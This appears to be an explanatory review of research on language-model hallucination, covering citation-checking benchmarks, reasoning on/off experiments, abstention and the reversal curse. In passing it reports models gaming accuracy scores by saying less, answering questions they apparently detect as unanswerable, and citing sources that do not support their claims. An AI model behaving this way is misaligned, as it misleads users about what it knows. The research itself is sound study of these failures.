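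FActScore (2023), an early test of this kind, checked the claims in biographies against Wikipedia. SAFE, a later tool, checks claims against the web. A language model extracts the claims from a text and rewrites each so that it makes sense on its own. For each claim, a model writes a search query, reads the results, and uses them to write the next query. After five rounds, it decides whether the results support the claim.

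SAFE works well for facts that an encyclopedia would state outright. But Fan and colleagues point out that it uses only the short snippets that a search engine returns. If the evidence is in a footnote or a table on page 30, SAFE can reject a true claim. It can also accept a false claim because a snippet happens to use similar words.

The HalluHard benchmark uses a judge that opens web pages and PDFs and searches for up to five rounds, until it has enough evidence. Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims by hand. The judge's verdicts matched the students' consensus 97% of the time on whether a cited source existed and its details were right, and 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. SAFE's verdicts matched 94% and 82% of the time. The students agreed with each other about 93% of the time on both questions.

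That check covered only ten responses, all on research questions. Still, a 12% error rate is too low to explain such bad results.

If a test counts only the share of claims that are true, a model can raise its score by saying less and sticking to the obvious. HalluHard partly avoids this by drawing five claims at random from each response, so a long answer contributes no more claims than a moderately short one. It still doesn't measure whether an answer left out something important.

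### HalluHard, with and without web search

HalluHard has 950 opening questions about law, medicine, academic research and programming. After each of the first two replies, another language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question, so each conversation has three replies. The model under test must cite a source for each factual claim. Half the research questions come from obscure papers with 5 to 30 citations, and half from papers with more than 1,000.

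Hallucination rate means something different here from its meaning in AA-Omniscience. For law, medicine and research it is the share of checked claims that fail either of two tests: the source must exist with the details given, and it must support the claim. For programming, where citations are rare, it is the share of replies that contain any invented software package or function. Here are the main results for two models that Fan and colleagues tested with and without search:

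| Measure | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, average of four fields | 60% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, average of four fields | 54% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, research: source missing or misdescribed | 39% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, research: source doesn't support claim | 84% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, research: source missing or misdescribed | 28% | 6% |
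| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, research: source doesn't support claim | 74% | 52% |

Search nearly eliminated invented sources, but it did much less to ensure that sources said what the model attributed to them. Even with search, the cited sources didn't support about half of GPT-5.2's research claims. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper, with the right details, for the claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper actually requires answers that don't change over time.

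Part of the trouble was that the models could not open PDFs from the search results. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, so the models may have cited papers after seeing little more than an abstract. Claude more often cited encyclopedia-style pages, while GPT tended to cite the papers themselves, which probably explains some of Claude's advantage. A model with a search tool has not necessarily read the documents it cites, so a claim with a link beside it may still come mostly from recall.

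Search did not always help. With search, GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Claude's rate on programming questions rose from 25.7% to 29.0%.

The 60% figure is the rate at which claims lacked the support that the model gave for them, so the share of claims that were false must be lower, perhaps much lower. If a model makes a true statement about a drug but cites the wrong guideline, HalluHard counts a hallucination. A model without search has to produce citations from memory, and models are bad at recalling arbitrary facts such as the exact details of a reference. The choice of topic and the demand for citations greatly affect the hallucination rate. On LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented topics, Fan and colleagues put the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5 models at around 1% even without browsing, while models from the same family had rates between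 54% and 85% on HalluHard without search.

The models in these results are also about a year old as of December 2026, and larger and newer models did better. Among OpenAI's models without reasoning or search, the average rate fell from 85% for the smallest GPT-5 to 72% for the full-sized one and 59% for GPT-5.2. Current models probably have lower rates, but the gap between finding a source and representing it correctly is unlikely to have disappeared.

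In the three fields that required citations, later replies had higher hallucination rates than earlier ones. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first reply reappeared later in the same conversation, so recalled errors became part of the context. In programming conversations, hallucination rates fell in later replies. These conversations usually moved from a broad request to a narrow one, such as fixing a particular function, which left less room for invention.

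### Getting it right every time

In AA-Omniscience, each model answers each question once. Jackson and colleagues justify this by showing that the overall net score barely changed over ten repetitions for a sample of models. That is a good reason to trust the score, but it doesn't show that the models gave the same answers each time. A model's accuracy would be just as steady if it got a different 36% of the questions right on every run.

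In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark about this kind of inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes 544 elementary tasks in groups of four closely related prompts. One task is to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Others involve simple arithmetic or following a rule for rearranging symbols. The researchers looked for tasks that most people would find easy and where a leading model's failure would seem absurd.

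The five best of 18 models got between 96% and 98% of single attempts right. They passed every group of variants when one success over several attempts was enough, but only 85.8% of groups on average when they had to succeed consistently over repeated runs and all the variants in a group. The best result for consistent success was 92.4%, which Rojas (2026) attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. The worst was 18.6%, from a model that could pass nearly every group at least once.

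Simple probability accounts for some of that drop. If each attempt has an independent 97% chance of success, four attempts will all succeed 89% of the time.

These results may not apply well to factual recall. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers, and misjudging steam in a photograph has little to do with failing to recall a date. The selection also favoured tasks that models perform unreliably, because each starting prompt had to produce at least one error when the developers ran it four times on each of five models. The exam is good evidence that a high single-attempt score can hide inconsistency, but it only weakly indicates how inconsistent models are on facts.

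A model that answers a question correctly once may therefore answer it wrongly the next time. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact, because another attempt or a different wording may produce the correct answer.

### Missing facts and facts out of reach

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience count an answer as wrong whether the model never stored the fact or stored it but couldn't recall it. Neither test includes a step like the one Calderon and colleagues used to distinguish these cases.

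Fan and colleagues tested models with 350 short questions about obscure and invented things. For art and academic research, they used identical question templates for invented items and for real but little-known ones, such as works by minor artists shown in local galleries or papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models abstained more often when the item was invented and gave more wrong answers when it was real but obscure.

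Their explanation is that an invented title never appears in the training text, whereas a minor artist may be mentioned a few times. The model recognises the artist's name, has too little information to answer, and guesses anyway. This seems plausible and is compatible with the incentive to guess, since a guess is more likely to be right when the question is half-familiar. But the experiment did not examine the models' internals, so it can't establish how much they had stored about any particular painting or paper.

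The distinction matters because a reasoning trace mainly helps with facts the model has stored. A model with 79% accuracy fails to fully answer 21 questions in a hundred, and the score doesn't show how many of those it could answer fully with more reasoning.

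## Experiments that switch reasoning on and off

Some models have a setting that turns reasoning on or off, so researchers can ask the same model the same questions both ways. Because the weights stay the same, any systematic difference in the answers comes from the reasoning. Benchmark rankings can't isolate this effect, because they compare models that also differ in size, training text and post-training.

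### Recall with and without a trace

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested recall with trivia questions from TriviaQA and real Google search queries from Natural Questions. For contrast, they included competition math problems from MATH. They switched reasoning off by forcing each model to produce an empty reasoning trace. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly without and with reasoning.

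| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 45 → 60 | 25 → 31 | 26 → 81 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 41 → 55 | 23 → 28 | 72 → 86 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12 → 13 | 7 → 7 | 66 → 65 |

Reasoning raised the score of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, by 15 points on trivia and 55 on mathematics. The smallest model gained almost nothing on trivia, perhaps because its 1.5 billion weights stored so few of the facts.

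The models also seem not to reason about trivia as well as they could. Adding "think step-by-step" to the question raised recall by 0.8 points on average, even though the models were already reasoning. Ma and Hewitt say the same words didn't help on MATH, and suggest that developers have trained models to reason about mathematics but not about their own memories. That explanation fits the three open models but not GPT-5.2, whose MATH score rose by 1.2 points with the extra words, at least as much as its recall.

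The researchers then trained gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA with a reward for correct answers. Its score rose from 60% to 70% on new TriviaQA questions and from 31% to 35% on Natural Questions. On SimpleQA, which covers much more obscure facts, it rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The reasoning traces grew only slightly, from 94 to 107 tokens, and often just reached the right answer sooner. Abstaining earned no reward, so the training encouraged guessing, as most benchmarks do, and some of the improvement may be better guessing.

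Training a model to reason may matter more than having it write out its reasoning. *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B, which has a built-in reasoning mode, with the older Qwen2.5-7B, which was told to reason step by step. On TriviaQA, reasoning raised the newer model's score from 51% to 60%, while the older model's score stayed at about 51%. The experiment didn't test recall alone, because the researchers also gave both models up to ten short retrieved statements related to the question, after removing any that contained the answer.

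### A hundred tries at the same question

Reasoning could raise accuracy in two ways. It could bring up facts the model would otherwise never produce, or it could make the model settle more often on answers it was already giving some of the time. To find out which, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, took up to 100 answers to each question and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If c of n sampled answers are right, then:

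pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of k that contain only wrong answers. A model that gets a question right 5 times in 100 has a pass@1 of 5%, a pass@10 of 42% and a pass@100 of 100%. Averaged over many questions, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At high k, pass@k is closer to coverage, the share of questions the model can answer correctly at all.

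The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions. EntityQuestions puts different names into fixed templates, so none of its questions are hard to understand.

Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and the gap between reasoning on and off often widened as k grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. If reasoning had only made likely answers more likely, the gap should have closed, because a model without reasoning would eventually produce the same answers.

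A model can get a high pass@100 by guessing. Suppose it picks evenly among ten plausible years for an event, one of which is correct. It will be right 10% of the time on one try, about 65% of the time within ten tries, and almost always within a hundred. Reasoning could therefore raise pass@k just by making guesses more varied. But that wouldn't raise accuracy on single answers, which also went up. Gekhman and colleagues also limited EntityQuestions to templates with many possible answers, which makes lucky guesses less likely. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to reason gave the right answer in a larger share of attempts when they reasoned. So guessing probably accounts for only a small part of the effect.

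A more practical objection is that the paper's summary measure gives most weight to high k, but chatbot users don't read a hundred answers to one question, and wouldn't know which was right if they did. The measure averages the relative improvement in pass@k over every k from 1 to 100, weighted by k, so values of k above 50 carry about three-quarters of the weight. By this measure, weaker models gained most from reasoning. That is good evidence that they held a lot of knowledge they couldn't easily reach, but the measure overstates the benefit to someone who asks once.

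Most of the improvement from reasoning came on simple questions, where there was nothing to deduce. About a tenth of SimpleQA Verified's questions are labeled as needing several steps. Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that reasoning helped more on these, but there were too few of them to rule out a larger benefit.

### Stored facts that models fail to recall

Calderon and colleagues studied the same question, but began by checking whether the model had stored a fact. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each fact. An automated process drew candidate facts from 10,000 Wikipedia pages, wrote the questions, and threw out a fact if any of its questions had more than one good answer.

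The storage test gave the model the passage leading up to the fact, typically about 100 words, and had it either continue the text or answer a question placed at the end. Reasoning was off so that the model couldn't work out an answer it hadn't stored. It answered eight times, and the fact counted as stored if more than half of the graded answers to either version were right. The same threshold applied to each of the four ordinary questions, which came without the passage.

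The GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models described earlier had stored nearly all the facts but couldn't directly recall a quarter to a third of them. With reasoning, they still failed on 11% to 12%. The definitions explain some of the gap between storage and recall, because a model needs to pass only one test to count as having stored a fact but four to count as knowing it. If it had an independent 93% chance of passing each of the four, it would pass them all only 75% of the time. A hundred words of context may also help a model guess a fact it hasn't stored, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

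Comparisons between kinds of fact are more informative, since the same rules apply to each kind. Calderon and colleagues measured how well known a fact was by the number of visits to its page. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 85% of the popular ones but only 63% of the obscure ones. Reasoning added 11 points for popular facts and 20 for obscure ones, which cut the gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

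For the best models, then, many errors on obscure Wikipedia facts are failures to recall something already stored in the weights, whereas learning theory attributes errors on rare facts to their absence from the training data. Wikipedia is a favourable case, however. Developers probably give it priority in training, and a fact from a little-visited Wikipedia page is still far better documented than most people's birthdays. The 94.5% storage rate for Wikipedia facts therefore doesn't imply a similar rate for facts in more obscure sources, such as parish council minutes.

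Smaller models are more likely to lack a fact altogether. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion. But failures to recall stored facts rose to as much as 40% without reasoning, because the larger models had stored many more facts that they could fail to recall.

The direction of a question also affects recall. A direct question, such as where Oasis played their first gig, follows the order of the source text. A reverse question gives the venue and asks for the band. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts when asked directly and 74% in reverse. With reasoning, it recalled about 95% and 93%.

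Earlier researchers took this difficulty as a sign that models learn a fact in only one direction. Calderon and colleagues tested that idea by offering four possible answers to each question. In this format, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. The models could evidently recognise the link in both directions. Recognising an answer is easier than producing one, since a model may be able to rule out the alternatives, but this also helps with direct questions.

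### Why a trace helps when there is nothing to work out

A reasoning trace about a simple fact contains no deduction, so it isn't obvious why it should help a model answer correctly. Gekhman and colleagues tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

One explanation is that the model benefits from extra computation, whatever the trace contains. A model does a roughly fixed amount of processing for each token, so more tokens before the answer mean more processing. To test this, the researchers replaced each trace with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. For example, the model gave the wrong year for Mary Engle Pennington's induction into the National Inventors Hall of Fame, but got it right after a long run of filler.

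Models might simply work better in reasoning mode because developers train them more in it. To test this, the researchers also tried a single "Let me think." in that mode, and it helped less than the long filler. On SimpleQA Verified, coverage improved as filler grew to about 2,000 tokens, but fell beyond about 4,000. In a similar result from Greenblatt, Gemini 3 Pro chained facts together better after a meaningless list of numbers.

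The other explanation, which Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming, is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. They extracted the facts from each trace and deleted any that restated the question or gave away the answer. They then switched reasoning off and asked the question again with the remaining facts in the context.

In one example, the researchers asked the model to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it incorrectly named Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then deleted the tenth king from that list and gave the model the other facts with reasoning off, and it again answered correctly. When they replaced the facts with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king. The model had the order of the kings in its weights, but it needed the first nine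 in its context to name the tenth.

On both question sets, the extracted facts raised coverage well above what filler of equal length achieved. On EntityQuestions, a bare list of facts worked as well as the full reasoning trace it replaced, at a fraction of the length. The filter removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so the answer's name could still appear elsewhere in the list and might have prompted the model to use it.

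Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the recalled facts drive most of the benefit. That holds for coverage over many attempts, but the pattern looks different for single answers. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that the model's ordinary accuracy with reasoning is 27.9% on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. If those figures cover the same questions, filler alone produced about 77% of the improvement on the first set and 87% on the second. For someone who asks once, much of the benefit of a reasoning trace may come from the extra processing, and little from its visible content.

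### False facts along the way

If recalled facts help a model reach the right answer, false ones might lead it to a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues examined 100 traces for each question and used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check each extracted fact separately. People checked a small sample of its verdicts and found almost no mistakes. The researchers set aside traces that had no facts or had facts the search couldn't settle, and divided the rest by whether they contained any false fact.

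| Question set | Right after a trace with only true facts | Right after a trace with a false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

These gaps don't show how much false facts lower accuracy, because a model that knows little about a subject will tend to get both the related facts and the final answer wrong, even if neither error causes the other. So the researchers also compared traces for the same question, using only questions with at least ten traces that contained a false fact and ten that didn't. For each question, they plotted the share of right answers after traces with a false fact against the share after traces without one. If false facts made no difference, the points would fall around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

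If the fitted line passes close to zero, a slope of 0.84 means that a question answered correctly after 50% of clean traces would be answered correctly after about 42% of the others. That is a much smaller effect than the table suggests, and even it may be an overestimate. With as few as ten clean traces for a question, chance makes the horizontal positions of the points imprecise, which flattens a fitted line even when there is no real effect. The comparison also shows only that the two kinds of error occur together. Showing that a false fact caused the wrong answer would require an experiment that inserts one.

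So a false statement in a trace is a sign that the answer may be wrong, whether or not it caused the error. Gekhman and colleagues estimated that choosing only traces that recalled some facts would raise accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%, and that also requiring those facts to be true would raise it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, accuracy would rise from 56.9% to 58.4% and then to 59.8%. These gains are modest for the amount of checking required, and a user who can search the web for every statement in a trace could usually search for the answer instead.

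### More answers and more wrong answers

The studies so far mostly count right answers. Other evidence shows that reasoning can also increase the number of wrong answers, because a model that reasons may attempt questions it would otherwise have declined.

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's April 2025 system card, a safety and testing report, for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI tested the models on PersonQA, a set of questions about people that can be answered from public facts. It reported that o3 hallucinated on 33% of the questions and o4-mini on 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1. Many news outlets then ran headlines saying that newer reasoning models make more things up.

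OpenAI attributed the higher rate to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false. It answered 59% of PersonQA questions correctly, compared with 47% for o1. The hallucination rates appear to be shares of all questions, in which case o1 left about 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%. Among the questions they answered, o1 was wrong about 25% of the time and o3 about 36%. So o3 was somewhat less reliable when it answered, but the doubling reported in headlines came largely from o3 answering more questions.

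PersonQA is also weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because all three models reason. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that the benchmark is internal to OpenAI and that the company seemed to have shared no further details. On SimpleQA, which is public, the gap was much smaller than on PersonQA, with o3 wrong on 51% of questions and o1 on 44%.

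Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, made a more direct comparison by switching reasoning on and off within the same model and counting abstentions. The table shows their results on 800 SimpleQA questions as percentages, first without reasoning and then with a modest amount of it. The last two columns are calculated from the other figures.

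| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 | 55 → 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 | 85 → 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 29.5 | 70 → 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 39.5 → 27.8 | 62 → 64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 | 95 → 90 |

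Reasoning doubled the number of right answers GPT-5 gave and reduced the number of wrong ones. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B recalled no more than before but abstained far more often, presumably because it had stored so few of these facts. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3 more right answers and 9 more wrong ones per hundred questions.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the most useful case, because Gekhman and colleagues tested it too. In both studies, reasoning clearly raised its accuracy. Zhao and colleagues told it to answer only when sure. Reasoning led it to attempt 29 more questions per hundred, of which it got about 10 right and 19 wrong. The extra right answers raised its accuracy, but its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) fell from −16.5 to −25.7, while GPT-5's rose from −4.4 to 26.5.

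Calderon and colleagues' results can't show whether reasoning makes a model more likely to guess when it is free to abstain. They grade a model on each question by dividing the number of right answers by the number of right and wrong ones, leaving out abstentions and partial answers. A model that answered correctly once and abstained seven times would get a perfect grade. This hardly affects their conclusions about recall, since they asked for a bare answer each time and fewer than 5% of responses fell outside the right and wrong categories.

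### How much reasoning

The first few hundred tokens of reasoning seem to produce most of the gain in accuracy. Zhao and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning in 14 models and found that most gained little or no accuracy beyond a low setting. On SimpleQA, the highest setting used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens as the lowest and raised the share of questions answered wrongly by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. At the highest setting, GPT-5 gave about as many wrong answers as it did without reasoning, but about twice as many right ones.

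Nearly all the new errors that came with more reasoning were on questions the model had previously declined to answer (95% for gpt-oss-20b). The few models that made fewer errors with more reasoning did so mainly because they declined to answer more often. For Grok 3 mini, 93% of the errors avoided by reasoning longer became abstentions.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers were more cautious at low reasoning settings partly because the model was cut off. At the lowest setting, it sometimes reached its limit before finishing its reasoning trace and replied that it didn't know. With a higher limit, it finished the trace and sometimes gave a confident wrong answer.

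Traces from gpt-oss-20b suggest another reason why longer reasoning produces more answers. In one example, the model suggested that a researcher had received an honour in 2005, mentioned sources it could not consult, and ended up "fairly sure" of the date, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, the human tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. This could happen because each sentence of a trace becomes context for the next.

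Some of their statistical evidence for this is less convincing. They report that wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through a trace at low effort but 17% of the way through at high effort. The high-effort traces had more than eight times as many tokens, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens, not fewer. Repeating an answer also doesn't prove that the repetition caused the model's confidence. Whether reasoning makes confidence a better or worse guide to accuracy is a separate question that requires measuring confidence directly.

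### Training a model to reason and training it to abstain

A model trained to reason keeps the effects of that training when its reasoning is switched off, so several studies compare a reasoning model with a version that had ordinary assistant training. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that the reasoning versions were less likely to abstain when a question was unanswerable, even in mathematics and science, the focus of their training. They sometimes expressed uncertainty in their reasoning traces but still gave a definite answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same weakness in seven reasoning models, which wrote traces at least as long for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones.

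*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) suggests that the models could detect that a question had no answer but answered it anyway. This is consistent with the incentive described earlier, because a model trained with rewards for final answers has little to gain from saying that a question has none.

These findings apply only partly to recall. No one can answer a mathematics problem with a missing number, and the context shows that the number is missing. Whether a model can recall an obscure date depends on its weights, which it can't inspect the way it can inspect its context. The comparisons also change the model's weights, not only whether it reasons. When Zhao and colleagues kept the weights fixed, reasoning made some models abstain more and others less.

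Training a model to abstain more doesn't necessarily make its answers better. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested small models with documents available and compared three that had extra training in abstention with their original versions. The largest of the three, with 7 billion weights, correctly declined 90% of unanswerable questions, up from 57%. But it attempted only 43% of the answerable ones, and was right on 57% of those it attempted, against 60% for the original. It declined more often overall but was no better at picking the questions it could answer.

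Newer models show the same trade-off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on AA-Omniscience and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score, which weighs right answers against wrong ones, was 57, lower than Mythos 5's by less than the margin of error. This comparison is between two different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

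Published scores can also hide the effect of reasoning effort. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave each score as "the maximum at any effort". Readers can't tell from such a table which effort setting produced a score or how many extra errors came with it. The best setting for one test may be a poor one for another, so the model might not achieve all the scores in the table at any single setting.

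### When the information isn't there

However long a model reasons, it can't recover a fact that left no trace in its weights. Zhao and colleagues state this formally using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If A is the right answer to a question, M the trained model and R the model's final reply, then:

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M)

The reply can't contain more information about the right answer than the model did, because the model produced everything in the trace. A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on accuracy. If the m possible answers are equally likely, the chance of not giving the right one is at least:

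1 − (I(A; M) + log 2) / log m

For a birthday the model never saw, I(A; M) is zero and m is 365, so the model will fail to give the right date at least 88% of the time. The true failure rate is about 99.7%, so the bound is loose, but it holds for a trace of any length. The bound doesn't show how close today's models are to the limit. They have stored facts that they can't recall, which suggests that many are well short of the limit, and that is why some reasoning helps.

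A search tool removes the limit by bringing new information into the context. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find. With search, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41% to 53% and cut its wrong answers from 17% to 8%. Without search, the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens but got no more questions right and answered over 10% more of them wrongly.

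## Experiments that put the same facts in the weights or in the context

A search tool helps a model partly by supplying facts it never learned, so the improvement doesn't show whether a fact the model has learned would be more useful in the context instead. This is hard to test with real facts, because researchers rarely know how often, or in what wording, a fact appeared in a model's pretraining text. So they write documents about invented people or things. They either fine-tune a model on these documents (train it a little further on that small set) or paste them into the context and leave the weights unchanged, then ask both versions the same questions.

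The most informative questions ask for something that the documents imply but don't state in that form.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, each in 30 wordings. One such fact is that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time", which implies that the director of "A Journey Through Time" is Daphne Barrington. Every wording of some facts put the name first, and every wording of others put the description first. The table shows how often the largest model answered correctly.

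| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

(The 50% is low partly because a whole description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.)

Given the description, the model assigned the right name no more probability than a random name from the training set, so it hadn't even partly learned the reverse. Adding other facts in both orders, to show the model that such sentences can be reversed, didn't help, and neither did using a much larger dataset.

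The likely cause is that when a model trains on a sentence that begins with Barrington's name, it practises predicting the description from the name but never the reverse. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this explanation in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. Ordinary training left accuracy on reversed facts near 0%. Two methods that hide words and make the model fill them in raised accuracy to between 17% and 100%, depending on the method and the dataset. When the researchers never hid the item that came first, accuracy fell back to 0%. Even the successful models seemed to store a fact and its reverse as two separate entries.

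Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in real facts. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named 79% of them. They then gave it the parents it had named and asked for the child. It answered correctly 33% of the time, even when one right answer in ten tries counted as a success. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son when given only her name. This is weaker evidence than the experiments with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid discussing private individuals. But base models from the Llama family, which had no such training, showed the same gap.

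Current models do much better on well-documented facts. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 with reasoning did almost as well on reverse questions as on direct ones, and models could often recognise the reverse answer in multiple choice. But in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that even trillions of tokens of training text don't remove the problem for obscure facts, because a few facts appear very often while most appear rarely, and a rare fact may appear in only one order. They propose training on every text twice, the second time backwards with the names left intact.

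### The same documents, read instead of memorised

Berglund and colleagues noted briefly that a model can reverse a fact when the fact is in its context. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) explored that observation in a full set of experiments with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, reported in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They compared a version of the model fine-tuned on the training documents with a version given the documents in its context. The context included all the documents where possible, but only an eighth of them for the largest datasets, because accuracy fell as the context grew.

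For the invented celebrities, the researchers compared the probability the model gave the right name with those it gave three wrong names. The model favoured the right name almost every time when the documents were in context, but almost never after fine-tuning.

The fine-tuned model scored near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. It consistently chose names it had been trained to produce over the correct name, which had appeared only at the start of a sentence in training. Fine-tuning had pushed the model towards a wrong answer even though the training documents contained the fact.

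Models given the facts in context outperformed models trained on them by a smaller margin on a hundred comparisons between nonsense words. A model that had learned "femp are more dangerous than glon" had to choose whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that nonsense words make a long context harder to use. When they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the model that had the documents in context also got many more of the celebrity questions wrong.

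Another experiment used syllogisms, in which two statements together imply a third. Given "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model should pick "All troff are yomp" from six possible statements. The fine-tuned model did better than chance, but the model with the documents in context did much better. Some of the fine-tuned model's success may have come from word association. A model that has seen troff near glon and glon near yomp may link troff to yomp without following the logic. This link gives the right answer for this syllogism but not for many others, such as those with "some" in place of "all".

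### Facts that support one another

Nothing else in the documents supports the facts about celebrities or the nonsense comparisons. Most real knowledge is more connected, so Lampinen and colleagues also took a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced its nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words. "Dogs" became "gruds", "mammals" became "abmes", and "warm-blooded" became "rony". They then generated 2,200 short encyclopedia-style articles.

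The model still did better with the facts in context, but only moderately. The fine-tuned model could now reverse some facts. If it had learned that birds include eagles and also that eagles have wings, it could connect eagles to birds in another way, even if it never derived the reversed sentence. The near-zero score on celebrities is therefore a poor estimate of how badly a model handles recalled facts in ordinary use, but a better one for facts that stand alone, such as who composed an obscure piece of music.

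The hardest questions concerned held-out categories, for which the documents gave only the larger category each one belonged to. For example, the only fact given about gruds might be that they are abmes. The model should then infer that gruds are rony, like abmes, and that everything else true of abmes is true of gruds. Having the documents in context barely helped with these questions.

A smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, however, did worse on some questions, including syllogisms, with the documents in its context than after fine-tuning on them.

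Lampinen and colleagues closed much of the gap by adding a model's inferences to the training set. Before fine-tuning, they had a model read the documents in context and write down what followed from them. It reworded and reversed single sentences, and drew out the consequences of whole documents by linking each one to the rest. The fine-tuned model then did about as well on the celebrity questions as the model reading in context, and better on many of the hierarchy questions.

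A model can use recalled facts as flexibly as facts in context if it has also trained on inferences drawn from them. This takes extra computation during training, and the model learns any mistaken inferences too. It also changes what the test measures, since a model that has trained on the reversed sentence can recall it instead of working it out.

### Chaining two facts

Other questions require combining two facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented couples and birthplaces. For example, Russ's marriage to Hay might appear in one document, and Hay's birth in a city called Showing in another. The training also included 450 worked examples of combining such facts about other people. The researchers then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born.

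The models mostly got this right when they wrote out their reasoning, but otherwise did no better than chance, even though they could recall both facts. When both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt, Llama 3 8B did better than chance even without writing out its reasoning.

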